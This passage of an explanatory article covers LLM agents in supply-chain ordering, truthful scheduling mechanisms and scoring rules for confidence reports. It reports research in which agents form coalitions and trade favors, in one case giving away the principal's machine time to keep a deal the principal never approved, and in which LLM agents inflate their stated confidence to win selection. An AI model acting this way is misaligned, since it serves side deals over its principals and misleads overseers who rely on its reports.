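More data did not always help. Giving GPT-4o mini a five-week demand history with an analysis of volatility cut its cost by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with this information than with current demand alone. Data on stock and goods in transit brought little benefit and often made the swings worse. Changing the stated goal from minimizing total costs to minimizing a weighted average of backlog and holding costs also had mixed effects. In Long and colleagues' cost figures, the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, although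 they call the effect on advanced models negligible.

The researchers drew 10 or 100 answers for each of Qwen's orders and used the most common one, but the runs still diverged widely. Using the median worked no better. Hägele and colleagues had found that averaging reduces variance when a model answers the same question many times. In the Beer Game, however, any small difference that remains changes the next week's stock and backlog, so agents in different runs soon face different questions. Long and colleagues also blame the model's ordering habits. If it overreacts to a backlog in most of its answers, the most common answer will also be an overreaction.

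Reinforcement learning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen on simulated games with random demand. They compared each decision with those the same role made in the same week of parallel games, and reinforced the ones that led to lower costs. Training on all four roles updated one shared model, and after training each agent saw only its own stage. On the standard demand pattern, the average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353 and the variation from 26% to 13%. The cap alone had reduced the variation about as much, so the main advantage of training over the cap was the lower average cost. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly.

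When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that training needs information about costs across the whole chain. But in the shared training, the reward that worked best also scored each agent on its own later costs, and rewards based on the chain's total cost worked less well. Separate training may therefore have failed more because experience wasn't pooled than because the agents lacked a common goal. To pool experience, independent firms would have to share operating records or agree on a common model, and a firm might still gain by switching to a different agent later.

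These results come from small or older models and one demand pattern with a single jump. The students are also a weak benchmark for a firm that could use an ordinary replenishment formula, which always gives the same order for the same inputs and so has no decision bullwhip.

### Partial sharing and mixed models

Other experiments were more favorable to sharing inventory data. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, used Croson and Donohue's version of the game, in which demand is random but every agent knows its range. They ran each setup 32 times for 20 weeks, with and without showing the agents one another's stock and backlog. The average variance of orders fell in all four single-model chains:

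| Model in all four roles | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.7 |

Customer demand in this game has a variance of 6.7, so even the best chain doubled it. People benefit less evenly from seeing everyone's inventory. When Croson and Donohue showed it to their players, order variance fell substantially for those upstream but hardly at all for those near the customer.

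The conflict with Long and colleagues' finding may come from the demand pattern, the models or the measure, since Jiang and colleagues report order variance here while Long and colleagues report cost. A regression by Jiang and colleagues may help explain it. Their agents consistently gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock, as people do, although a good ordering rule weights them equally. Such agents may not benefit from more figures about goods in transit. Ordinary code can add stock and goods on order, subtract the backlog and calculate the order correctly.

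Full sharing may also be more than firms will accept. The same group, Jiang, Hong and colleagues, tested sharing between only two neighboring stages in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026). Sharing between any one pair reduced the variance of orders for DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. The researchers describe the benefit as comparable to that of full sharing, but their tests show only that partial sharing was better than none. Still, a retailer and its direct supplier need not wait for the whole chain to agree before they start sharing.

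The two studies' results on mixing models seem to conflict. In the first, putting one stronger agent at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that stage's cost but raised the chain's total cost, unless the agents shared information. In the second, replacing two Llama agents with stronger models reduced the swings to about the level of an all-Qwen chain. Those two agents shared information with each other, which probably explains much of the difference.

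The first result shows an incentive problem even though no firm misreports anything, because a firm can gain from an upgrade that costs its partners more. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to self-interest, but they had given each agent the goal of minimizing its own costs. A company that owns the whole chain can judge an upgrade by total cost. Separate firms would need a contract that charges each for some of the costs it causes, or at least an agreement to share data before anyone upgrades.

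### The order in which to try the remedies

A deployer first needs a baseline, which it can get by replaying ten past demand paths through a simulation of the chain, 30 times each. The variance between runs on the same path, averaged over the ten paths, gives the decision-driven part of order variance. The variance of the ten path averages gives the demand-driven part, slightly inflated by the noise that remains after averaging 30 runs. The deployer can then make one change at a time and replay the same paths.

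| Step | Remedy | Measurement that shows whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady prices, binding orders and separate ordering days | Variance of real orders divided by variance of real sales, especially around shortages, promotions and common ordering days |
| 2 | Code that calculates routine orders from a slow-moving forecast and counts goods on order | Decision-driven variance, which should be zero for these orders, and the variance ratio at each stage |
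| 3 | Current customer demand for every stage | Demand-driven variance at the upstream stages |
| 4 | A cap on orders or spending | Largest order and cost of the worst run, plus stockouts when demand really surges |
| 5 | A different model, or joint training | Total chain cost and decision-driven variance on demand paths not used in choosing or training the model |

The first two steps take priority because they remove causes of the swings and need no new model. After the second, the LLM agent handles only exceptions, such as a promotion or a late ship, so the later steps matter mainly for those orders. The third step may require paying the retailer, which supplies the data while the upstream firms gain most. The cap should stay even if it rarely limits an order, since it protects against a single absurd one. Joint training comes last because it needs pooled data and access to the model's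 weights, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

Small improvements take many runs to detect. If costs vary by 45% between runs, a deployer needs about 320 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in average cost. If costs vary by 12%, about 23 runs of each are enough.

Low order variance alone can also be misleading, because an agent that orders 8 cases every week has steady orders even when customers want 12. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for LLM inventory managers, therefore measures cost, stockouts and stock turnover as well as how much variability grows from one stage to the next.

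## Assigning and scheduling work among agents

A firm also has to decide which production line, carrier or software agent does each job. The charge for padded time estimates described earlier applied to an agent that already had the job. When agents compete for jobs, their estimates also determine who gets the work, so the payments have to give them a reason to estimate honestly. A standard payment rule does this while still minimizing total cost, but if the aim is to finish early, requiring honest estimates can make the schedule several times longer.

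### VCG payments

Suppose a scheduler has to divide some jobs among n agents. Agent i needs tᵢⱼ hours for job j, and only agent i knows these times. Each hour costs the agent 1, so its utility is its payment minus the hours it works. The scheduler asks each agent for its times, then assigns the jobs and sets the payments.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG) chooses the assignment with the lowest total reported cost. It then pays agent i

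pᵢ = (lowest total cost without agent i) − (cost of the other agents' jobs in the chosen assignment)

After subtracting its own true cost, the agent is left with

uᵢ = (lowest total cost without agent i) − (cost of the other agents' jobs + agent i's true cost)

Agent i's report can't affect the first term. The second term is the total cost of the assignment, which the scheduler minimizes when agent i reports honestly. Honesty is therefore best whatever the others report. An honest agent also never loses money, because adding an agent can't raise the lowest total cost.

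The same reasoning works when agents want something instead of having work to do. If x* is the chosen allocation, agent i pays

maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

which is the value the others lose because agent i takes part. This is the Clarke charge, and in a second-price auction it equals the second-highest bid. An agent that does work saves the others work, so its charge is negative and it receives money.

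Suppose agents A, B and C need 4, 6 and 9 hours for a job. A gets the job and is paid for 6 hours, the time the job would take without A, so it gains 2. Reporting 5 would change nothing for A, but if it reported 7, B would get the job and A would lose that gain. If B reported 3 to win the job, it would be paid for only 4 hours while working 6, a loss of 2. As in the second-price auction, the guarantee that no agent gains by misreporting holds only for an agent acting alone.

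VCG also has drawbacks. In this example, the buyer pays 6 for work that costs 4. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026), which applies VCG to supply-chain planning, notes that the payments don't balance and that calculating each agent's payment requires solving the planning problem again without that agent.

The solver must also find the true optimum. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) combined VCG payments with a fast greedy assignment in 20 settings. An agent could gain by misreporting in the 13 settings where the greedy assignment was not optimal, but had essentially nothing to gain in the other seven.

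### Why the cheapest assignment can finish late

With ten such jobs, VCG assigns all of them to A, which finishes after 40 hours. If A did five jobs, B three and C two, the makespan (the time at which the last agent finishes) would fall to 20 hours, but the total work would rise from 40 hours to 56.

*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) describes the worst case for VCG, in which there are n jobs and each takes the same agent 1 hour and any other agent slightly longer. VCG gives every job to the fastest agent, which needs n hours, although n agents working in parallel would finish in little more than one. VCG's makespan (the time until the last job finishes) can't be more than n times the shortest possible. In the best schedule, each of the n agents works for at most the makespan, so the total work is at most n times the makespan. VCG minimizes total work, so its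 total, and therefore its makespan, is no higher than that.

A fixed limit on jobs per agent can reduce the delay without weakening the incentive to report honestly, provided the scheduler sets it before seeing any reports. If each agent can take at most five of the ten jobs, VCG gives five each to A and B, and they finish after 30 hours instead of 40, but the buyer pays 90 instead of 60. The limit can't be lower than five here, because the payment formula requires that the remaining agents be able to do all ten jobs when any one agent is left out. With a limit of four, B and C could do only eight jobs without A.

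### Limits on every honest rule

In *Algorithmic mechanism design*, Nisan and Ronen conjectured that with n agents, no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a makespan less than n times the shortest possible, which is the bound VCG already achieves. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, even for rules with unlimited computation. If the scheduler knew the true processing times, a standard algorithm could quickly find a schedule at most twice as long as the best one.

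Randomization reduces the best achievable ratio by only about half. A rule is truthful in expectation if reporting honestly gives each agent the highest average payoff over the rule's random draws, whatever the others report. Li proved in November 2026 that the best such rule has a ratio of (n+1)/2 for seven or more agents. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) proved the same lower bound that month in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, as did Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*.

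| Agents | Best deterministic guarantee | Best guarantee in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | About 1.51 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | Between 3 and 3.28 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

With ten agents, the schedule can take 10 times as long as necessary under the best deterministic rule and 5.5 times as long, on average, under the best random one. These are worst cases over all possible job times, so ordinary schedules may do much better. In the example with ten jobs and three agents, VCG took twice as long as necessary, compared with a worst case of three times.

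Li's rule builds on an older one that divides each job among the agents in proportion to the inverse square of their reported times. For times of 4, 6 and 9, the shares are 61%, 27% and 12%. Li treats such shares as probabilities and coordinates the draws for different jobs so that one agent is unlikely to get too many jobs.

Truthfulness in expectation assumes that an agent cares only about its average payoff and can't foresee the random draw. That may not hold for an LLM agent that has been told to avoid losses or that can read the random seed. A universally truthful rule is safer. It picks at random among deterministic strategy-proof rules, so honesty remains best even for an agent that knows which rule was drawn. Anastasiadis and colleagues give one whose ratio is n/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than n, though that term may be large when there are few agents. An older universally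 truthful rule guarantees about 0.84n, or 8.4 for ten agents.

### The star behind the lower bound

The figure of 5.5 comes from an example with ten jobs and ten agents, one of which is the hub. Each job takes a suitable agent 1 hour and any other agent far longer. Only the hub is suitable for the first job. Each of the other nine jobs has two suitable agents, the hub and a different partner each time. The construction is named for its drawing, which has the hub at the center and a line to each partner. In the best schedule, the hub does the first job and each partner does its own, so everyone finishes after an hour.

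To find that schedule, a rule has to consider all the jobs together. Taken alone, each shared job has two equally fast candidates, so a rule that treats agents alike gives each a chance of one half. If the rule decides every job this way, the hub expects to work

1 + 9 × ½ = 5.5 hours

or (n+1)/2 hours with n agents.

The hard part is proving that a truthful rule can't spare the hub by considering the times reported for all the jobs together. Li shows that for any rule that is truthful in expectation and has a finite guarantee, there is another with the same guarantee in which an agent's chance of getting a job depends only on the times reported for that job. This second rule does badly on the star, so neither rule can have a guarantee better than (n+1)/2.

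Wang and colleagues use another argument, which helps explain why honesty is so restrictive. Under an honest rule, an agent's chance of getting a job equals the rate at which its utility falls as its time for that job rises. For each job, these chances must also add up to 1 across the agents. Applied to the joint effect of a group of jobs on the assignment, these two facts give one equation per job and one unknown per agent. After they adjust the rule in a way that preserves its guarantee, the only solution for a group with at least as many jobs as agents is no joint effect. Smaller groups can still have joint effects, but Wang and colleagues use a star made of many small jobs to show that these effects can't shift enough work off the hub.

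### When one number describes each agent

The limits apply when an agent's times can vary freely from job to job. If a single private number describes each agent, such as its hours per standard job, a rule that makes honest reporting each agent's best choice can achieve the shortest makespan. The rule only has to ensure that an agent never gets more work by reporting a higher number. For each job, it then pays the highest number the agent could have reported and still received that much work.

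Suppose A and B, which need 4 and 6 hours per job, share three identical jobs, and the scheduler picks the assignment that finishes first. With B's report at 6, A's workload depends on its own report as follows:

| A's reported hours per job | Jobs A gets |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 | 2 |
| 6 to 18 | 1 |
| Above 18 | 0 |

If A reports 4, it gets two jobs for 18 + 6 = 24 and gains 24 − 8 = 16. If it reports 7, it gets one job for 18 and gains 14. If it reports 1, it gets all three for 18 + 6 + 2 = 26 and again gains 14. By the same method, B gets one job and receives 12. The work takes 8 hours instead of the 12 it would take under VCG, but the buyer pays 36 instead of 18.

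With many agents and jobs, finding the exact optimum takes too long. *Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents* (Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) gives a fast randomized rule that is truthful in expectation and comes as close to the optimum as the designer wants. A buyer that doesn't want to depend on one supplier can split the work, as in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026). Splitting it by the inverse-square shares above raises the average cost per job from 4 to 5.1.

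A single number poorly describes an agent that writes code quickly but checks invoices slowly. A scheduler may instead be able to classify each job as short or long for each agent. Wang and colleagues cite a deterministic rule for the case where every job takes each agent one of two publicly known times. Its makespan is at most twice the best possible.

The scheduler can also get around the limits by paying after the work is done. Nisan and Ronen show that an optimal mechanism exists if the scheduler can verify the actual times, although the mechanism may need a great deal of computation. The scheduler can reimburse each agent's actual hours and add a bonus equal to the time its participation saves, calculated from its actual hours and the others' reports. In the example, B alone would need 18 hours and the two together need 8, so A receives 8 + 10 = 18. B receives 6 + 4 = 10, which brings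 the total to 28 instead of 36. If A reported 7 to avoid work, the schedule would take 12 hours and A's bonus would fall from 10 to 6.

The log is the weak point, because B could take 8 hours over its job instead of 6 without delaying the schedule or losing anything. This payment requires logs that distinguish work from waiting.

### Bids, prices and queues

Many multi-agent systems use a simpler protocol from 1980, the Contract Net. A broker announces a job, agents reply with bids, and the broker awards the job to the best bidder. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) used it to assign computing tasks from self-driving cars to nearby servers. The broker collects 40 tasks at a time, and each server bids the earliest time it could finish each task. The broker starts with the safety-critical tasks, in order of deadline, and gives each to the server that can finish it first.

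This scheduler completed 90.2% of safety-critical tasks on time, compared with 83.8% for the best of 15 standard methods. Zakerian then removed its parts one at a time and found that the auction contributed nothing. The whole advantage came from batching the tasks and handling the critical ones first. A layer of LLM agents that adjusted the scheduler's settings made no difference under steady load and added half a percentage point during a surge. The servers in this test calculated their bids from their own clocks. If they belonged to separate firms that earned money per task, they would have a reason to promise finish times they couldn't meet, and the Contract Net has no payment rule to prevent this.

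A market can instead put a price on each hour of machine time. *Auction protocols for decentralized scheduling* (Wellman, Walsh and colleagues, 2001) studies when there are prices that lead every bidder to choose its part of a good schedule. Such prices don't always exist. Suppose a machine has two free hours. One job needs both and is worth 3, while another needs either hour and is worth 2. The first job should get the machine. Each hour must cost at least 2 to keep the second job's owner from buying it, but then the first job's owner would have to pay at least 4 for something worth 3.

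Bidding for hours separately also risks winning only some of them. *Price Prediction Strategies for Market-Based Scheduling* (MacKie-Mason, Osepayshvili and colleagues, 2004) uses price forecasts to try to manage this risk. Selling hours in combinations also addresses it, but *On auction protocols for decentralized scheduling* (Hall and Liu, 2011) shows that an optimal schedule can still lack supporting prices for the combined goods that Wellman and colleagues defined. Under VCG, which doesn't need a price for each hour, the first owner gets both hours and pays 2, the value the second owner loses.

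*Coordination mechanisms for selfish scheduling* studies coordination mechanisms, which use no payments. Each machine publishes a rule for ordering its queue, and job owners choose a machine. Suppose two identical machines face jobs of 1, 1 and 2 hours. If both machines run the shortest job first, the short jobs take one machine each and the long job finishes after 3 hours. If both run the longest first, the owners of the short jobs avoid the machine with the long job, and everything finishes after 2 hours. But under longest-first, the owner of a short job can move it ahead by claiming that it is long. Owners can also misreport under shortest-first, by claiming that a long job is short, but a machine can prevent this by stopping any job that exceeds its stated length.

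### Coding agents sharing one machine

All of these rules assume that agents use the mechanism as designed. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026) tested what happens when agents can also make deals. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation, but they shared one machine for running code. Each agent began with 1,000 credits and, in the standard setup, had 25 minutes per task. It worked through up to four tasks and could keep notes from one to the next.

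An agent requested machine time by stating the queue position and number of seconds it wanted, making a bid and giving its reasons. It could then exchange private messages with the other agents. After that, every agent submitted a ballot with its preferred order, and the scheduler used the ballots to allocate time. The instructions made bids the main criterion.

Kumar and colleagues analyzed more than 1,500 trajectories, or records of agents' work, from eight models. They sorted the negotiating behavior into 21 categories. The four newest large models often added arrangements of their own, as these percentages of negotiation rounds show:

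| Behavior | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading present favors for future ones | 19 | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Forming a coalition | 14 | 10 | 27 | 16 |
| Giving up a better option out of loyalty to a coalition | 11 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Favoring a coalition partner over an agent with a similar claim | 2 | 3 | – | 6 |

The other four models, which were older or smaller, showed none of these behaviors, except that gpt-oss-120b traded some favors. Some agents kept promises even when it put them at a disadvantage. One gave up a slot because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." In doing so, it gave up its principal's machine time to honor a deal the principal had never approved. The exclusionary coalitions in the last row were rarer but took time away from agents with equally good claims.

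Agents seem to need memory to trade favors and form coalitions. When Kumar and colleagues removed GLM-5.3's memory, favor-trading fell from 18% of rounds to zero and coalition-forming from 27% to zero. A deployer could try deleting an agent's record of past negotiations while keeping its notes on its task, though the experiment didn't test that.

Extra credits helped mainly at first. A GLM-5.3 agent with 500 more credits than its rivals took first place in 45% of rounds while it had over two-thirds of its budget left, and in 11% once less than a third remained. Overall, it took first place in 34% of rounds, above the 20% that five equal agents would each average if all took part in every round.

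Language models did the classifying, so the percentages are approximate. Kumar and colleagues also haven't established whether the arrangements made the group's work better or worse. The experiment does show that some models will form coalitions without being told to, and VCG offers no protection against agents acting together. But it doesn't show how agents would behave under VCG, because SCARCE's combination of bids and ballots wasn't designed to make honest bidding optimal.

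### Auctions that route tasks to language models

Several recent systems use auctions to decide which model handles a task. Their claims of truthfulness depend on who holds the private information and what the proof assumes.

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a system that buys the steps of a workflow from competing providers. Each provider's only private information is its cost per unit of work. The amount of work is public and includes the extra reading when a task moves to a provider that hasn't seen the earlier steps. A higher reported cost never brings a provider more work, so the one-number payment rule makes STAR strategy-proof. The proof requires an exact solver and public information about workloads and which providers can do each step. It therefore doesn't cover a provider that exaggerates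 its abilities or substitutes a cheaper model.

STAR minimizes the buyer's expected payment, not the cost of the work. It ranks providers by a virtual cost,

φ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c)

where F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is at most c, and f is the density of that distribution. For a provider whose cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and some upper limit, this equals 2c − a. A provider with a = 2 that reports 5 has a virtual cost of 8, and one with a = 4 that reports 5.5 has a virtual cost of 7. The second gets the work despite its higher cost. This handicap makes it less profitable for providers that are probably cheap to hold out for high payments.

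In simulated markets, this ranking cut payments by 22% to 31% when providers' cost distributions had very different shapes. When all costs were uniformly distributed, it cut payments by 1.5% to 3.3%, and most of these cuts could have been due to chance. In one simulation, payments fell by 27% while the cost of the work rose by 15%. A buyer that gets the distributions wrong may save less, but the rule remains strategy-proof as long as virtual cost rises with reported cost.

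In *IEMAS*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group despite the shared surnames, use VCG to match clients' requests to agents. They say in their summary that the design guarantees truthful reports of capability, but their theorem covers only clients' reports of what a request is worth to them, and it assumes that agents report their costs honestly. That assumption may be reasonable when the platform can measure every token, but the design does not protect against an outside provider that overstates its costs.

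In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026), providers' bids reflect their own estimates of success, and the winner's payment depends on whether an evaluator accepts the answer. The incentive-compatibility proof requires the buyer to fix the evaluator in advance. It also assumes that seeing rivals' bids wouldn't change a provider's estimate of its own chances, which may fail if low bids are a sign that a question is hard. If those bids would change the estimate by at most δ, a provider can gain at most Vδ from a false bid, where V is the value of an accepted answer. With V = 20 and δ = 0.1, that limit is 2.

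Other systems use market terms more loosely. In *Agora* (2026), the platform itself calculates each "bid" from a model's calibrated confidence and its cost, so the auction is a scoring formula. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assigns tasks by reputation, capability and workload, and records them on a blockchain. It reports high success rates over 50 simulated rounds, but these don't show whether an agent could gain by claiming a skill it lacks.

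### Choosing a rule

A company that owns all the agents and can predict job times from its logs doesn't need an auction. Zakerian's results suggest it should first improve how it batches and orders tasks. With separate owners, the choice depends mainly on whether an early finish is worth paying for, and VCG is the natural default when it isn't. Otherwise, the scheduler should look for a way to verify hours or describe each agent by one number before accepting the general limits.

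| Situation | Rule to try | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, and logs predict job times | Ordinary scheduling code without payments | Forecast errors and missed deadlines |
| Separate owners, and low cost matters most | VCG, with a fixed limit on jobs per agent if delays are a problem | The solver finds the exact optimum, and the others could do the work without any one agent |
| Early finish matters, and one number describes each agent | Shortest schedule, with the highest qualifying report as the payment for each job | A higher report never brings more work, and the budget covers the payments |
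| Early finish matters, times vary by job, and the scheduler can verify hours | Reimbursement plus a bonus for time saved | Logs separate work from waiting |
| Early finish matters, times vary by job, and the scheduler can't verify hours | VCG with a fixed limit, or a universally truthful random rule for large groups | Makespan on past workloads, compared with the best possible |
| Job owners compete for a shared machine | VCG for whole packages of hours | Private messages, and deals that carry over between rounds |

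## Rewarding honest confidence reports

Some agents report a probability instead of a cost or a time. Suppose a delivery goes missing, and several agents each propose an explanation and state their confidence in it. The manager has time to investigate only one, so a coordinating agent passes on the explanation with the highest stated confidence. If an agent earns credits or future work when the manager reads its explanation, it gains by overstating its confidence. Paying for accuracy reduces this incentive, but eliminates it only if the payments also cancel the benefit of being selected.

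### The Brier score

A scoring rule pays an agent for a probability report once the truth comes out. Let r be the reported probability that an explanation is right, and let y be 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, has a version in which higher is better:

S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²

A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the explanation is right and 0.19 if it is wrong.

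A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the agent's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. If the agent believes the probability is q, its expected Brier score is

q[1 − (r − 1)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = q, so the score is strictly proper. Exaggerating by d lowers the expected score by d². An agent with a belief of 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if it reports honestly and 0.67 if it reports 0.9.

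Some natural scoring rules aren't proper. If the rule subtracted the plain distance between r and y instead of its square, the same agent would expect 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from reporting 1.

### Why the score fails at a cutoff

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, analyze a coordinator that selects the agents with the highest reports. Let b be the benefit of selection to an agent and η the weight on its Brier score. An agent just below the cutoff can cross it by exaggerating by d, which gains b and costs ηd². The lie pays whenever

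b > ηd²

With η = 1 and b = 0.1, an agent can gain by exaggerating its confidence by up to 0.316. Raising η to 10 lowers this limit to 0.1. No finite weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, because the penalty for a small exaggeration shrinks with its square while the benefit of crossing the cutoff stays the same.

A coordinator that approves actions above a fixed confidence threshold can raise the threshold to allow for exaggeration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an agent that wants approval to act and a coordinator that should approve any action with more than a 0.4 chance of success. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agent and the Brier score has a weight of 1, the agent will exaggerate by up to √0.09 = 0.3. If the coordinator sets the threshold at 0.7, the agent will reach it only when it believes the chance of success is above 0.4, and will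 always reach it in that case. The coordinator therefore approves the right actions even though many of the reports are false.

This method needs no payments beyond the existing score, but it assumes that every agent exaggerates whenever that benefits it. An honest LLM agent with a belief of 0.5 would report 0.5, and the principal would wrongly reject it. The method also fails if approval is worth more than 0.36, because an agent with a belief below 0.4 would then gain even by reporting 1. Where agents compete for a limited number of places, the principal has no fixed bar to raise because the cutoff depends on the agents' reports.

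The threat of losing a good reputation doesn't guarantee honesty either. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who pays an agent a fee for each task she delegates. If she believed that every report was honest, she would blame failures on bad luck, so the agent would lose no trust by falsely claiming high confidence. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium in their game. When they told an LLM its true chance of success on each task, it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where the LLM had to judge its own chances, playing the game doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192.

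### Compensation, a Clarke charge and audits

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to pay an expert who has a stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park, but the forecaster has ties to the owner of a banquet hall. The mayor can pay a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision, so that the payment and the benefit add up to the proper score. In Lovén and Tarkoma's setting, every payment rule that keeps reports honest amounts to a proper score minus exactly the value of approval, so the designer can't avoid this subtraction.

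Zhou and colleagues call this rule compensated proper scoring and extend it. Their own mechanism, audited pivot scoring, works as follows:

1. The coordinator announces the value of each place and the probability ε of an audit. Agents report their confidence, and the coordinator fills the places so as to maximize the total of place value times reported probability.
2. It charges each selected agent the benefit of selection.
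3. It also collects the Clarke charge from VCG, which here is the reported value that the others lose.
4. It audits contributions at random, including rejected ones. An audited agent receives its Brier score, and if the coordinator selected its contribution and the contribution is right, the agent also receives the value of its place.
5. It divides these audit payments by ε. If it audits a quarter of contributions, it pays four times as much for each, so the average payment is the same as under full auditing.

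Suppose there is one place, with a value of 1, and selection gives an agent a benefit of 0.1. Agent A reports 0.7, and agent B believes that its own explanation has a 0.6 chance of being right. B's expected payoffs are:

| Payment rule | B reports 0.6 and loses | B reports 0.71 and wins | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit only | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.760 | 0.848 | 0.088 |
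| Compensated score | 0.760 | 0.748 | −0.012 |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.760 | 0.648 | −0.112 |

Under the last rule, B pays a Clarke charge of 0.7 for the place and expects only 0.6 back from the audit, which adds 0.1 to its loss.

As under VCG, an honest report leads to the selection that is best for the agent after the charges, whatever the others report. An honest report also gives the highest expected Brier score, so no other report does as well. Without the Brier score, B would have no reason to prefer 0.6 to any other report below 0.7, since they all lead to the same selection.

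### How LLM agents responded

Zhou and colleagues tested the rules on 200 web-search queries. For each query, six agents competed for two places. Two ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers first fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for a final confidence report under different payment rules.

When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request to report again. Of the agents that started below the cutoff, 95.8% crossed it. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. Under the neutral request, reports changed by an average of 0.185 from their initial values, but none crossed the cutoff.

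This was a hard test of the Brier score because selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1. With those values, almost any exaggeration that wins a place increases an agent's payoff. The agents exaggerated less than a payoff-maximizing agent would have, so the result doesn't show how they would behave if selection were worth only 0.1.

In a second experiment, the agents could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report but didn't point out the best one:

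| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff | Queries with the correct selection and order | Reports with the highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Compensated score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% |

Under the uncompensated score, more agents crossed the cutoff with the calculator than without it, probably because the calculator showed them how much they could gain. Both compensated rules nearly eliminated the exaggeration. The simpler one selected correctly more often, by 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Audited pivot scoring had fewer crossings and a slightly smaller average squared error, 0.403 against 0.412. The researchers didn't test either compensated rule on LLM agents without the calculator, so a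 deployer should give agents a calculator.

The evidence for the extra charges comes mainly from simulated agents. Zhou and colleagues replaced the LLMs with a program that chose the report with the highest payoff, then added random errors to its payoff estimates. With errors of 0.05, the compensated score led to the wrong selection in 18.6% of cases and audited pivot scoring in 11.2%. Audited pivot scoring did better because it lowers an agent's payoff more for lies that change the selection. But the real LLM agents picked the best report less often under audited pivot scoring, which is more complicated, and this outweighed its advantage. The compensated score is therefore the better starting point if the coordinator knows what selection is worth.

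### Known benefits, audits and credits

The coordinator often doesn't know that value exactly. It can measure the credits it hands out, but not the future business that an outside provider expects from being selected. Boutilier shows that a principal who doesn't fully know the expert's stake can generally limit misreporting but not prevent it.

Suppose selection is worth 0.02 more to B than the coordinator charges. B then gains by exaggerating whenever its belief is within 0.14 of the cutoff under the compensated score, but only within 0.02 under audited pivot scoring. In simulations where the charge was off by 5%, the share of correct selections fell from 100% to about 15% under the compensated score and to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring. Neither rule did well, but audited pivot scoring, though more complicated, is worth considering when the benefit of selection is uncertain.

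The coordinator must also audit rejected work. If it scored only selected contributions, B would expect a score of 0.748 if it exaggerated and won, and nothing if it was honest and lost, so the scoring would give B a reason to exaggerate. Auditing rejected work is easy for the missing delivery, because finding the true cause shows which explanations were right. It is much harder for a supplier's promise to deliver on time, because nobody learns whether a rejected supplier would have kept its promise. To find out, the coordinator could sometimes give a low-ranked supplier a small order at random, though this would cause some late deliveries.

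Rare audits also make the payments erratic. With an audit probability of 0.1, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as high in a database-diagnosis task. The coordinator audited nobody in over half of the rounds. A selected agent pays its charges in every round but receives audit payments only occasionally, so it needs a balance large enough to cover several rounds in a row without an audit.

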